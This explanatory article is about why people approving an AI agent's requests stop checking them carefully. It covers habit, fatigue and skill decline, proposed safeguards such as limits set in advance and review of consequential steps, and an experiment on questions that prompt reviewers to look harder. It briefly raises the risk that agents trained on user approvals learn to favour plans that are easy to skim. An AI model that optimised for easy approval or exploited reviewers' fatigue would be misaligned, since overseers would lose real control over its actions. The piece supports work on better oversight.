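Part of the cause is habit. If almost every request is harmless, people get used to approving them and find it hard to switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task. Judging a request properly also requires knowing the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong, and the agent produces this information faster than anyone can read it. Meanwhile, the user wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced programmers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would follow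 its plan.

People's skills may also decline. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare emergencies when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues think the same will happen to people who only approve an agent's work. More speculatively, they warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users could reward agents for plans that are easy to skim.

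How carefully a user can check an agent's requests depends on how many there are. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times a day. Spending a minute on each request would take the user three hours and 20 minutes, perhaps more time than the agent saves. She could get through them in ten minutes by spending three seconds on each, but she could hardly judge anything in that time. Mitchell and colleagues propose setting limits in advance on what the agent may do without asking, and having software check whatever doesn't need human judgment. If that left 20 requests in this example, she could spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour.

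A harmful action might be among the 180 she no longer sees, so Mitchell and colleagues would require explicit verification before consequential steps. They would also let users review related changes as one batch, which makes it easier to see how the changes fit together. Batch review works for edits to a document, but it comes too late for a payment or a deleted database.

They recommend that the organisation schedule breaks, shifts, and regular work without AI. They also suggest monitoring whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the employer measures, for instance by waiting before they click. Breaks and planted errors have the advantage of not depending on tired users to recognise that they are tired.

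These are proposals, drawn largely from research on older kinds of automation. One is to interrupt users at important moments with questions such as what assumption an approval rests on. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested something very similar in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council minutes. Three of the plans had a planted fault, such as a missing step.

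Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered changes or failures accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but no group differed reliably from the control group in over-reliance.

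Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. Their results support only the narrower claim that it worked better than the question about changes. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who looked for assumptions were actually less accurate than the control group. Participants considered the question about changes more helpful, so a company that chose by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.
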